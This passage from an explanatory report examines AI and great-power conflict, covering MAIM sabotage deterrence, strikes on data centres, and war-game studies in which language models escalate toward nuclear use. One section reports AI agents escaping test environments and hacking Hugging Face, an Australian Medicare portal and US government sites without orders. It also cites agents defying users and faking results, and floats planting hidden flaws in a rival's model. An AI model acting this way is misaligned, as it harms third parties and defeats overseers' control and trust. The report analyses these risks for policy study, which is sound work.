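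The narrative that China is racing to AGI could also become true. Huang argues that chip bans give Chinese companies a reason to improve. Beijing would have good reason to subsidise chips even if it cared little about AGI, because Washington has repeatedly cut off its supply. The planned $70 billion in incentives is therefore ambiguous evidence. If an American official took it as proof that China was racing to AGI and tightened the controls, Beijing would have another reason to spend more.

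## Would threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project keep the peace?

Export controls can make it harder for a rival to build superintelligence, but they can't stop a project that already has enough chips. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that governments would sabotage such a project before it succeeded. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They hoped that no state would attempt to dominate AI if every state expected its rivals to wreck such an attempt.

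"Superintelligence Strategy" argued that a rival's superintelligence would endanger other states whether or not the rival kept control of it. If the rival kept control, it could dominate them. If the rival lost control, the AI could threaten everyone's survival. The paper therefore expected a great power to act before it knew whether the rival would keep control.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a ladder of threatened responses. A state would spy on its rival's progress, then secretly interfere with the training of a model. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, then missile or drone strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest measures gives the rival a chance to back down and may show that harsher ones are unnecessary.

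The three men thought MAIM already described the situation, at least roughly. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain why in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. The best AI models need data centres that cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be easily put underground. Most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Spies and military hackers also routinely prepare to disrupt rivals' technology, so they would need little persuading to sabotage an AI project.

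A state that could sabotage a rival's project might not dare to. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that governments regard training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage. Abecassis asks why states aren't already going beyond export controls and using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. States may think superintelligence is still far away, but until they behave differently, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is better understood as a forecast of what they will do than as a description of what they do now.

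Its supporters want governments to prevent miscalculation by discussing which projects they consider too dangerous and how they would respond to them. Governments should also build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals inspect the sites. Finally, the supporters want governments to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals fear losing the ability to stop them. This last measure conflicts with the advice of Frelinger and Mueller, who want AI systems that can survive an attack.

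The main attraction of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is that it might ease the commitment problem. If a declining state could still cripple a rising rival's AI later, it wouldn't have to trust the rival's promises. It could enforce a promise not to build superintelligence, which few other proposals would allow.

Threatening sabotage can keep the peace only while sabotage remains possible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, warns that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack. A rival that expected this would have a reason to strike early, so the threat could lead to the preventive attack it was meant to make unnecessary.

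### How does MAIM differ from nuclear deterrence?

The name recalls Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. The two kinds of deterrence work quite differently:

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What governments watch for | Missile launches, which are usually easy to detect | AI research, most of which is commercial |
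| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A project that a rival considers too dangerous |
| Who survives the response | Enough weapons survive a first strike to devastate the attacker, so both countries could be destroyed | Both countries probably survive, and the victim keeps most of its armed forces |
| What a state gains by acting first | Very little, because the victim can still retaliate | Possibly a lead in AI, if its own project survives |

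Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The Cold War was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM depends on a constant threat to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference but don't think it matters much. They say MAIM needs neither retaliation nor certainty about who carried out an attack, because a government may abandon a project that it expects anyone to sabotage. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. Within six months, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The war may have had other causes, but it makes the comparison less reassuring, because those efforts had not kept the peace.

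A state that sabotages a rival while continuing its own project looks like it is trying to win. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China did this. He thinks a China frightened enough to attack would probably also agree to limit its own AI, which would make its motives more believable. But the Americans would have to hear and believe that offer soon after an attack.

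### Could a government tell when to act?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments can't follow one another's progress well enough for MAIM to work. Chips and data centres are visible but may be poor guides to what a laboratory has achieved. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with its R1 model, built with much less computing power than American companies were using. Progress may also come in sudden bursts and at many sites. Spying could make matters worse, because a spy who checks whether a rival is close to superintelligence can also steal the means to build it.

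Because of these problems, a government might needlessly attack a rival that is stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, or it might miss a real breakthrough until it is too late.

Reducing false alarms tends to increase the risk of missing a real threat, and vice versa. Imagine that one of 50 large AI projects abroad is a bid for dominance, and that analysts would flag such a project 90 per cent of the time and a harmless one 10 per cent of the time. They would usually flag the real bid, but also about five harmless projects, so only about one alarm in six would be correct. If they demanded stronger evidence, they might flag just 1 per cent of harmless projects but catch the real bid only half the time. About half of their alarms would then be correct, which is still a poor basis for bombing a data centre.

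Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the inspections they propose would improve visibility. They are right that frightened governments might attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But a declared policy of sabotage could make an attack more likely, because military staffs would prepare for one and leaders might feel they had to carry out the threat.

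Inspections are also hard to obtain by threatening sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could demand them this way, but Abecassis calls the idea circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to respond to something it can't detect without the inspections. The state could threaten unrelated targets instead, but he thinks its rival would have reason to resist such blackmail.

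Even with good information, governments would need to agree on what they were looking for. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop the next generation of AI without human help. In 2026 Amodei warned that AI was already doing more and more of this work. If AI did 60 per cent of a company's research one year and 70 per cent the next, the increase would not be an obvious reason for an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this the salami-slicing problem, since a state can approach the line in small steps.

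Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has tested the threat by shutting down the American power grid. The example is only partly convincing, because everyone would recognise a national blackout caused by hackers as an attack, even if they disagreed about how serious it was. But a company that trains a better model may not think it has done anything to another country.

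### Would anyone carry out the threat?

In an earlier essay, Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. They feared that the two sides would watch each other so anxiously that they would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

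Supporters of MAIM can reply that an attacker wouldn't need to hit every target. If the dangerous project used five data centres, the attacker could strike those five, or the power lines that supplied them. But it would have to know which five they were, so the credibility of the threat depends on how good the attacker's intelligence on the project is.

The victim might also retaliate. In 2018 the US government declared that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a severe enough cyberattack, and Wildeford and Delaney think this could deter China from sabotaging an American project. As an invented example, suppose China rates the harm of being dominated by the United States at 100 and the harm of a nuclear war at 1,000. It thinks an American project has a 40 per cent chance of leading to domination, and that attacking the project has a 5 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war. The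 expected harm is 40 if China waits and 50 if it attacks, even if the attack is certain to stop the project, so China should wait. If it thought domination was 60 per cent likely, the expected harm of waiting would be 60, and China should attack if it was certain to stop the project.

So American leaders would have to guess how frightened Chinese leaders were. They might guess wrong, especially since China, as Delaney notes, has issued many "final warnings" without following through. Hendrycks and Khoja think gradual escalation would solve this problem, because small attacks would prove that a state was serious. But Quek's experiments suggest that an attack mild enough to be safe might not convince anyone.

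TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay in favour of MAIM, recommends that the United States make its threats more credible by expanding its capacity for cyberattacks. This would create another security dilemma, because many of the new cyberweapons could also shut down China's ports or banks.

### Would sabotage delay a project for long enough?

Even successful sabotage might achieve little. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they could go back to an earlier version if someone corrupted the training. Wildeford and Delaney add that a government could rebuild a ruined data centre or move the work elsewhere. According to Abecassis, even Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges for enriching uranium, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

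If an attack at the start of a four-month training run destroyed 11 per cent of the chips, and the developer carried on with the rest, the run would take about two weeks longer. To delay it by six months, the attacker would have to destroy 60 per cent of the chips. Abecassis has often seen the American and Chinese teams in war games sabotage each other's AI projects, much as the two countries do in Root's model. The attacks slowed development, but he hasn't seen any stop it. He admits the sample is small.

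The threat of a delay may be too weak to deter anyone. The RAND critics argued that a state that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose that a government gets 100 if it builds superintelligence first and 50 if it either stops or is sabotaged. It does better to try, because even with a 90 per cent chance of sabotage, the attempt is worth 55 on average.

The threat of sabotage would deter the government if being sabotaged left it worse off than stopping. If wasted spending also left the government with only 30, it should stop when the chance of sabotage was above about 71 per cent. If the attacker also damaged the rest of its economy and left it with nothing, that threshold would fall to 50 per cent. Abecassis therefore thinks MAIM would have to rely on attacks on targets beyond AI, which would be much more likely to start a war.

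Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money protecting its project, which would leave less for research. If states threatened only the most dangerous methods, such as fully automated AI research, the rival might also choose safer ones. This is a reasonable defence, but a policy that only slows a rival down is much less valuable if it also brings a serious risk of war.

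Delaney mentions two ways an attack could do lasting damage. China could insert hidden flaws into an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and the US government might then be afraid to use the model for military purposes. This might be fairly effective without much violence. China could also explode a nuclear weapon high above the United States, producing an electromagnetic pulse that could set AI development back by years, but this would probably look like the start of a nuclear war.

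### Have data centres been attacked in a war?

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports that another drone landed near a third Amazon data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The guards, fences and cameras meant to keep intruders out of the buildings were no use against drones.

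In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Iran had an obvious reason to exaggerate, but there is good evidence that the March strikes did lasting damage. More than six months later, damaged sites in both countries were still mostly offline and Amazon hadn't said when it would finish repairing them, according to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Tangermann (2026) reports in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* that some customers permanently lost data.

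The attacks support the claim that large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. A drone costs far less than the building it can disable. The attacks also show that repairs can take longer than six months, Delaney's threshold for a successful campaign against American AI.

Amazon told its customers to move their work to other regions, and AP found that the disruption was local and limited. A developer with spare chips elsewhere could move its work too, so a similar attack wouldn't necessarily delay a superintelligence project by six months. The strikes may have affected investment more. OpenAI had agreed to use part of a huge data centre complex in Abu Dhabi, but by September it hadn't signed a lease, possibly for other reasons.

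The attacks are even weaker evidence about deterrence. Iran was already at war, and there is no sign that it was trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Tom's Hardware couldn't confirm at the time, in *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026), that Iran had aimed at the data centres, although the later Wall Street Journal article treats them as targets. The data centres were also in small countries without nuclear weapons, so Iran took a far smaller risk than China would by bombing a data centre in Texas.

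The war creates a new difficulty for MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a state fortifies its AI projects and refuses to negotiate, its rivals will have good evidence that it is hostile. Since March 2026 any company that owns a data centre has had an innocent reason to fortify it, so a concrete roof or an air-defence battery is now much weaker evidence of a bid for dominance.

### Would an earlier red line help?

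Abecassis wants governments to deter an earlier and more visible activity than automated AI research. They could, for example, object to a rival producing advanced chips or gathering too many of them in one place. A chip factory is hard to hide, and a state that did either would still need a long time to build superintelligence. Its rivals would therefore have time to check their information and try milder measures before using force.

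He acknowledges the drawback that the world would have to wait for some of the benefits of advanced AI. An early line would give everyone more time, but it would also make the threat harder to believe, because few governments would risk a war over a chip factory that might be years away from producing anything dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier lines, and think inspections could help states commit to them.

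If two governments agreed on such a limit and on a way to verify compliance, the threat of sabotage might help enforce the limit. Sabotage would then be more like a punishment for breaking a treaty, whereas in MAIM's basic form each government decides alone when its rival has gone too far. This version is the most promising, but it depends on the agreement that MAIM was supposed to make easier to reach.

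Delaney has tried to estimate how likely the basic form is to work. He thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happened, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down to avoid a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 per cent chance that it would work.

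The same figures imply a chance of about 17 per cent that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down. For every three times the threat worked, there would be two violent confrontations between the countries. Such a confrontation might not become a war, and the estimates are only one researcher's judgement. He also notes that the probabilities affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans to escalate. Even so, a policy with these odds would be a very risky way to keep the peace.

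### A warning that goes wrong

Hendrycks and Khoja say that if all other communication fails, a state can use a small attack to tell a rival that it has crossed a line. In the following invented crisis, country B tries to send country A such a message.

| Day | What happens | What better information would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's largest developer fills a new data centre with chips and stops publishing research. B's analysts decide that it has automated its AI research. In fact, it is training a commercial model and guarding its trade secrets. | If inspectors had seen what the chips were doing, B would have had no reason to act. |
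| 3 | B's hackers ruin a week of training as a warning. B says nothing, so that it can deny responsibility. | A private message could have told A that B planned nothing more. |
| 4 | The hackers' code spreads to a power company and blacks out an air base. | If B had known that the base and the data centre used the same power company, it could have chosen another target. |
| 5 | A finds the same code, inactive, in its national power grid. B put it there a year ago in case of war, but A suspects that a larger attack is about to begin. | If A had known how often B hides such code in peacetime, it would have been less alarmed. |
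| 6 | A disables B's cyber headquarters. This also cuts off some of B's missile-warning radars, so B expects an air attack and fires missiles at A's data centres. | If A had known about the radars, it could have chosen a safer response. |

B's warning led to inadvertent escalation, and the blackout made it worse by accident. By the sixth day, both governments believed they were defending themselves.

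A's decision that day can depend on a single fact. Suppose a large attack would do A 100 units of harm if it waited, and striking first would prevent the attack but do A 30 units of harm whether or not B was going to attack. A should strike only if it thinks an attack is more than 30 per cent likely. Before its investigators find the hidden code, it puts the chance at 10 per cent. It assumes they would find such code 90 per cent of the time if B was planning a large attack and 15 per cent of the time if it wasn't. The discovery raises its estimate to 40 per cent, so it strikes.

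But Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that military hackers prepare such attacks even when tensions are low. If A knew that it would find hidden code 60 per cent of the time when B wasn't planning anything, finding it would raise A's estimate only to about 14 per cent, and A should wait.

B could have supplied some of this information, but it had reasons not to. If B had admitted to the warning, A might have felt obliged to punish it. If B had revealed where its code was hidden, A would have removed the code. A also had reason to keep inspectors out of the data centre, because they might have stolen the model.

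Better information would also have helped less if A's developer had really been close to superintelligence, as B's analysts believed on the first day. An accurate report would then have given B a stronger reason to attack, and a clear warning would have given A a reason to protect the project or finish it sooner.

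## Could AI systems themselves set off or speed up a crisis?

The invented crisis over country A's data centre began when B ordered its hackers to attack. In 2026, AI agents broke into a company's and a government's computers without anyone ordering them to, so a crisis could also begin without such an order. AI could also worsen a crisis that people started, by giving leaders bad advice or less time to think.

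### What did agents do without orders in 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with their usual restrictions loosened. Agents running on the models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They obtained login credentials and moved through parts of its network. The Media Line's *OpenAI Goes Rogue in ‘Unprecedented’ Attack, Hacks Startup During Testing* describes Hugging Face as a likely source of information that could improve the agents' test score. OpenAI said a research model it used only internally was mainly responsible.

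Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company did not know whose agent it was when it reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI admitted responsibility five days after the announcement, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports. Henrys' *Advanced AI models went rogue and hacked startup in 'unprecedented incident'* reports that Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, had suspected a leading AI developer because the agent was so sophisticated. He said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. OpenAI could have acted sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

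An earlier break-in took much longer to come to light. In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get unpublished data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It accessed unpublished totals and the names of internal files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from documents released by the Australian government.

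| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security flaws | 83 |
| 15 September | Officials confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the break-in | 92 |
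| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

Australian officials rated the impact as low, but the deputy prime minister called the break-in "utterly unacceptable". The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to Sam Altman about the delay and OpenAI's use of a public inbox. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that a taskforce would consider whether anyone had committed a crime. Albanese also wanted to know why the government's own systems had not detected the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

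On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used American government websites in unexpected ways, collecting public information from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reports that one agent got the census data with login details it had found online. The incidents took place over the summer, but OpenAI told the agencies only in the few weeks before the disclosure. Altman admitted that the company had not disclosed some incidents as quickly as it would have liked.

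Transluce, a laboratory that evaluates AI systems, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the Education Department's civil rights website. ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports that Transluce found further activity aimed at the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and several states. Some of it was "not clearly attributable to OpenAI", so even specialists investigating the activity could not always identify its source.

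Other incidents suggest that these were not isolated mishaps. Conger and Kim, in *OpenAI's AI tried breaching 4 other targets, without prompting*, count at least four attacks or attempted attacks on government and university websites in May and June, including the one on Medicare. The Decoder reports that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. Because that total includes faked results, which are much less serious than hacking a government, it is a poor guide to how often agents might cause a diplomatic incident.

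### What if the target had been a hostile state's ministry?

The known victims of these break-ins were in the United States or allied to it, and they blamed OpenAI, not the US government. A hostile state would probably suspect American spies first, for example if Chinese officials found an intruder in a ministry's files and traced it to American servers.

A government that asked Washington about an intrusion might not get a correct answer. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by reviewing billions of test and training runs, and it may not have known about the break-in for almost eight weeks. If the portal had been Chinese, an American president could have sincerely but wrongly told Beijing during those weeks that no American was involved. When the truth came out, Chinese officials might well have decided that he had lied.

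A company's admission that its AI agent was responsible for a break-in would reduce suspicion of its government, but how much would depend on the target. Suppose Chinese officials initially see an 80 per cent chance that the US government ordered a break-in. The intruder took only health statistics, as would happen in 10 per cent of break-ins ordered by Washington and 60 per cent of those by runaway agents. Out of 100 break-ins, 8 of the 80 ordered ones and 12 of the 20 accidental ones would involve only health statistics, so the chance that Washington was responsible falls to 40 per cent. An American company then says that its agent did it. If companies would say this after 75 per cent of real accidents, and as a cover story after 25 per cent of ordered break-ins, the chance falls further, to about 18 per cent.

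The same admission would do much less good if the agent had strayed into files that a spy would want, such as the defence ministry's. Let us assume that half of the break-ins ordered by Washington would target the ministry, but only 5 per cent of those by runaway agents would end up there. The officials should then be about 98 per cent sure that Washington was responsible, and the company's admission would lower that only to 93 per cent.

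Every real accident also makes a government's claim that an attack it ordered was an accident more plausible. If governments made that false claim as often as companies truthfully admitted accidents, an admission would no longer help other states tell an accident from an attack.

Even so, a single break-in like the one in Australia would probably not lead to a serious conflict. Governments often spy on one another's ministries, and the usual response is to repair the damage, protest and spy in return. The danger would be greater if an agent disabled something important, or if it turned up in a military network when the two countries were already close to fighting. In the invented crisis, A and B went from a warning to missile strikes in six days. OpenAI took 83 days to email the Australians, and no one noticed the email for another day and a half.

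A company might be even slower to contact a hostile government. Its lawyers could worry about sanctions or helping a foreign military, and its own government might want to examine the evidence first. The other country's foreign ministry could take each day of silence as a sign of guilt.

### Choosing a response before knowing who attacked

In a RAND exercise called "Robot Insurgency," participants played the US president's senior national security advisers and had to recommend how he should respond to an attack by an unknown enemy. Predd and colleagues describe four two-hour runs that began in spring 2025. Each had 11 to 14 participants, including current and former officials and researchers.

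In the first half, hackers had taken over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. The players didn't know who was behind the attack. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried it out and were spreading through the world's computer systems, for reasons nobody understood.

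The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the incident an act of war that called for a strong response and preparations to stop China from moving against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a runaway AI was responsible, they thought the United States needed China's help very quickly to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. They recognised that the United States couldn't threaten China around Taiwan while asking for its close cooperation.

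A wrong guess in the first week could therefore have made the right response in the second week much harder. Waiting was also risky because another attack might come, and the players said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive measures. They found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of important infrastructure and cutting off data centres that might be infected. They also wanted a way to tell quickly whether an attack by an agent was deliberate.

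Hugging Face faced this last difficulty on a small scale. Safety rules stopped leading American models from analysing the attacker's stolen credentials, so the company used a freely available Chinese model instead. A government that suspected China of an attack would be reluctant to use a Chinese model to investigate it.

The exercise can't show how likely such an attack is, because its designers chose the scenario. Predd and colleagues also changed the scenario slightly between runs and don't say how many players blamed each suspect. But the finding about attribution came up in all four groups and doesn't depend on the more extreme parts of the story. After a much smaller attack, leaders could still have to decide whether to confront China or ask for its help.

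### How could AI distort decisions in a crisis?

In a crisis that people start, AI could affect what leaders see, what they fear and how long they have to decide. Johnson examines these effects using Posen's theory of inadvertent escalation. Posen identified three main causes: the security dilemma, the "fog of war" and offensive military plans.

An AI-enabled weapon that a state builds for conventional defence can create a security dilemma if a rival sees it as a threat to its own nuclear forces. Commanders also have to gather and interpret information in the confusion known as the fog of war, and Johnson expects fast and complex digital operations to put more strain on their judgement. AI that found targets quickly could also make offensive plans, like NATO's in Posen's example, more tempting.

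Johnson also draws on the strategist Herman Kahn, who described escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs, from minor disputes to all-out nuclear war. AI might add new rungs or let a conflict skip some, and two governments might disagree about which rung they were on. For example, one might set its air defences to fire automatically as a precaution, and the other might take this as a sign of an imminent attack. Johnson was writing in 2021 and had no evidence from the use of AI in a major crisis, so he could only suggest how it might cause escalation.

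In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the danger depends mostly on how confident a state is that it could retaliate after a nuclear first strike. A confident state has time to check a warning and is less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways. A state that fears losing its whole arsenal in minutes may be more willing to automate its warning system, let local commanders launch without asking permission, or put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted than the United States to take such steps.

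Competition over AI could weaken a state's confidence that its nuclear forces would survive an attack. If the United States used AI to track another country's submarines and mobile launchers, that country might respond by automating its own forces. Like Fearon, Horowitz doubts that a disarming strike would be practical, and says that watching the oceans would take a huge number of sensors. But a country with an exaggerated fear of being tracked might still automate its forces.

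People may also trust a machine too much, which psychologists call automation bias. In 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. An officer with more faith in the system might have reported an attack. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it didn't flag and followed its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it.

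Automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, can make a more accurate system more dangerous. Suppose an old warning system gives one false alarm a year and officers recognise 95 per cent of them as false, so they believe one every 20 years on average. A new system gives one false alarm every five years, but officers trust it so much that they recognise only half as false. They then believe one every ten years on average.

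Officers might also make the opposite mistake. After a few accidents, they might ignore a system that had become very good, and lose the extra time it could have given them to check an alarm. Horowitz thinks experience and training will eventually bring people's trust into line with what the machines can do, which would make the early years the most dangerous. He admits there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability.

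### Would language models start a nuclear war?

Several researchers have studied how AI would behave in a crisis by having language models play national leaders. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published one of the first large experiments, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, in 2024. In each simulation, the same model ran all eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 kinds of action that ranged from sending a message to launching nuclear weapons. Rivera's team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI hadn't trained to act as an assistant. Each simulation began either in peacetime or with an invasion or a cyberattack.

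All five models escalated to some extent, often in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races but rarely used nuclear weapons. The untrained version of GPT-4 was the most violent, which suggests that a developer's training can make a large difference. The models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues asked 214 national security experts to play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play the same game. The experts and models made broadly similar choices, but they differed over particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. When the models simulated a discussion among advisers, the advisers disagreed too little. Telling the models that the advisers were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths"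 did not significantly change the models' decisions.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of them. This is the basis for the study's best-known figure, cited in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), that models resorted to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. They usually used battlefield weapons, and all-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or accepted all its opponent's demands, however badly it was losing.

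The main weakness of Payne's study is that the game may not resemble a real crisis. A model loses nothing if it destroys an imaginary city, and it may have learned from novels and war games that stories about nuclear crises are supposed to escalate. Listing nuclear use among the available moves could also make a model more likely to treat it as normal. The small number of games is less of a problem. If the games were independent, a result of 20 out of 21 would make it unlikely that the true rate in this game was below about 75 per cent.

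Small changes to the set-up can also have large effects. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in Payne's open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it knew that a game would end at a fixed time. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter reused an earlier war game and added two simple measures that an ordinary user could take, and escalation fell substantially. Their study is the closest thing to a replication of the early experiments, and it suggests that the models' aggression depends partly on how people use them. But a staff officer in a hurry might not take those measures, and real crises usually have deadlines, as did the games in which GPT-5.2 was more aggressive.

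No government has said that it would let a language model decide whether to go to war, so the experiments would be a poor forecast of policy even if they showed exactly how models behave. They are more useful as a warning about relying on models for advice. Even a president who would never let a model make the decision might have to choose from options that his staff had drafted with one, and he might not notice if the model had left out backing down.

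### If people still decide, where is the danger?

AI Frontiers argues that people worry too much about machines launching nuclear weapons. No one has data from past nuclear wars on which to train a model, and an enemy could try to deceive it with false information. American law calls for human control of nuclear decisions, and in 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch. Political leaders are also unlikely to give up the most important decision of their lives. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the Chinese military had published found none for a system to make nuclear decisions.

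The published requests might not include a secret programme, but they fit what outsiders know about Xi's tight personal control of China's nuclear weapons. The argument is convincing for the final decision to launch, but weaker for the many smaller decisions that officers make before a crisis reaches a president, because an air-defence commander may be glad to hand some of those to a machine.

According to AI Frontiers, the more realistic danger is that AI will make people more likely to start a nuclear war themselves, through arms racing, miscalculation and speed. In earlier arms races, a country could be well behind and still feel fairly safe. Between 1908 and 1912, Germany launched only 59 per cent as many large warships as Britain, but its fleet remained a threat. China has deterred the United States with about 16 per cent as many nuclear warheads. But leaders seem to think the loser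 of the AI race will get nothing, so even a small gap can frighten them.

Miscalculation is likely partly because each side keeps its best military AI systems secret, so nobody can rehearse how they will interact, and they may first meet in a real crisis. Fake images can also mislead leaders, and according to AI Frontiers, American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to images made by AI. Rivals may also misjudge each other's AI capabilities, which are harder to count than bombers or missiles. Even with those weapons, many Americans in the 1950s wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead, first in bombers and then in missiles.

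Speed could make all of these mistakes harder to correct. Suppose a clash would go through eight rounds of retaliation before either side used its most destructive weapons. If ministers took six hours to decide on each response, they would have two days to discover that the first attack was an accident. If automated systems responded within 30 seconds, the ministers would have four minutes. The attack on Hugging Face gives some idea of how fast agents can act. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company reconstructed more than 17,000 events from a single weekend, or about six a minute over two full days.

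AI has already helped armed forces to fight faster. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, about one every four minutes, using AI to help analyse and assign them. Many officers worked in parallel, so each may have had much longer than four minutes to consider a target. But an officer who approves a long list of machine-selected targets has less control than one who chooses each target. The war also shows that fast targeting doesn't automatically lead to nuclear war, although Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

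The greatest concern in AI Frontiers is manoeuvring hypersonic missiles, which use AI-enabled guidance and are harder to detect early. Leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to check a nuclear warning and decide what to do, but these missiles could leave them less than ten. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first few days and then had time to reject them.

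However, shorter warning time doesn't always force a leader to decide sooner. A president who is sure that his submarines would survive can wait to see whether the missiles are real, because he could still retaliate. If Horowitz is right, the lost minutes matter most to a government that already doubts its ability to retaliate, which is also the kind most likely to rely on machines to save time.

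## How can a state show that it will hold back?

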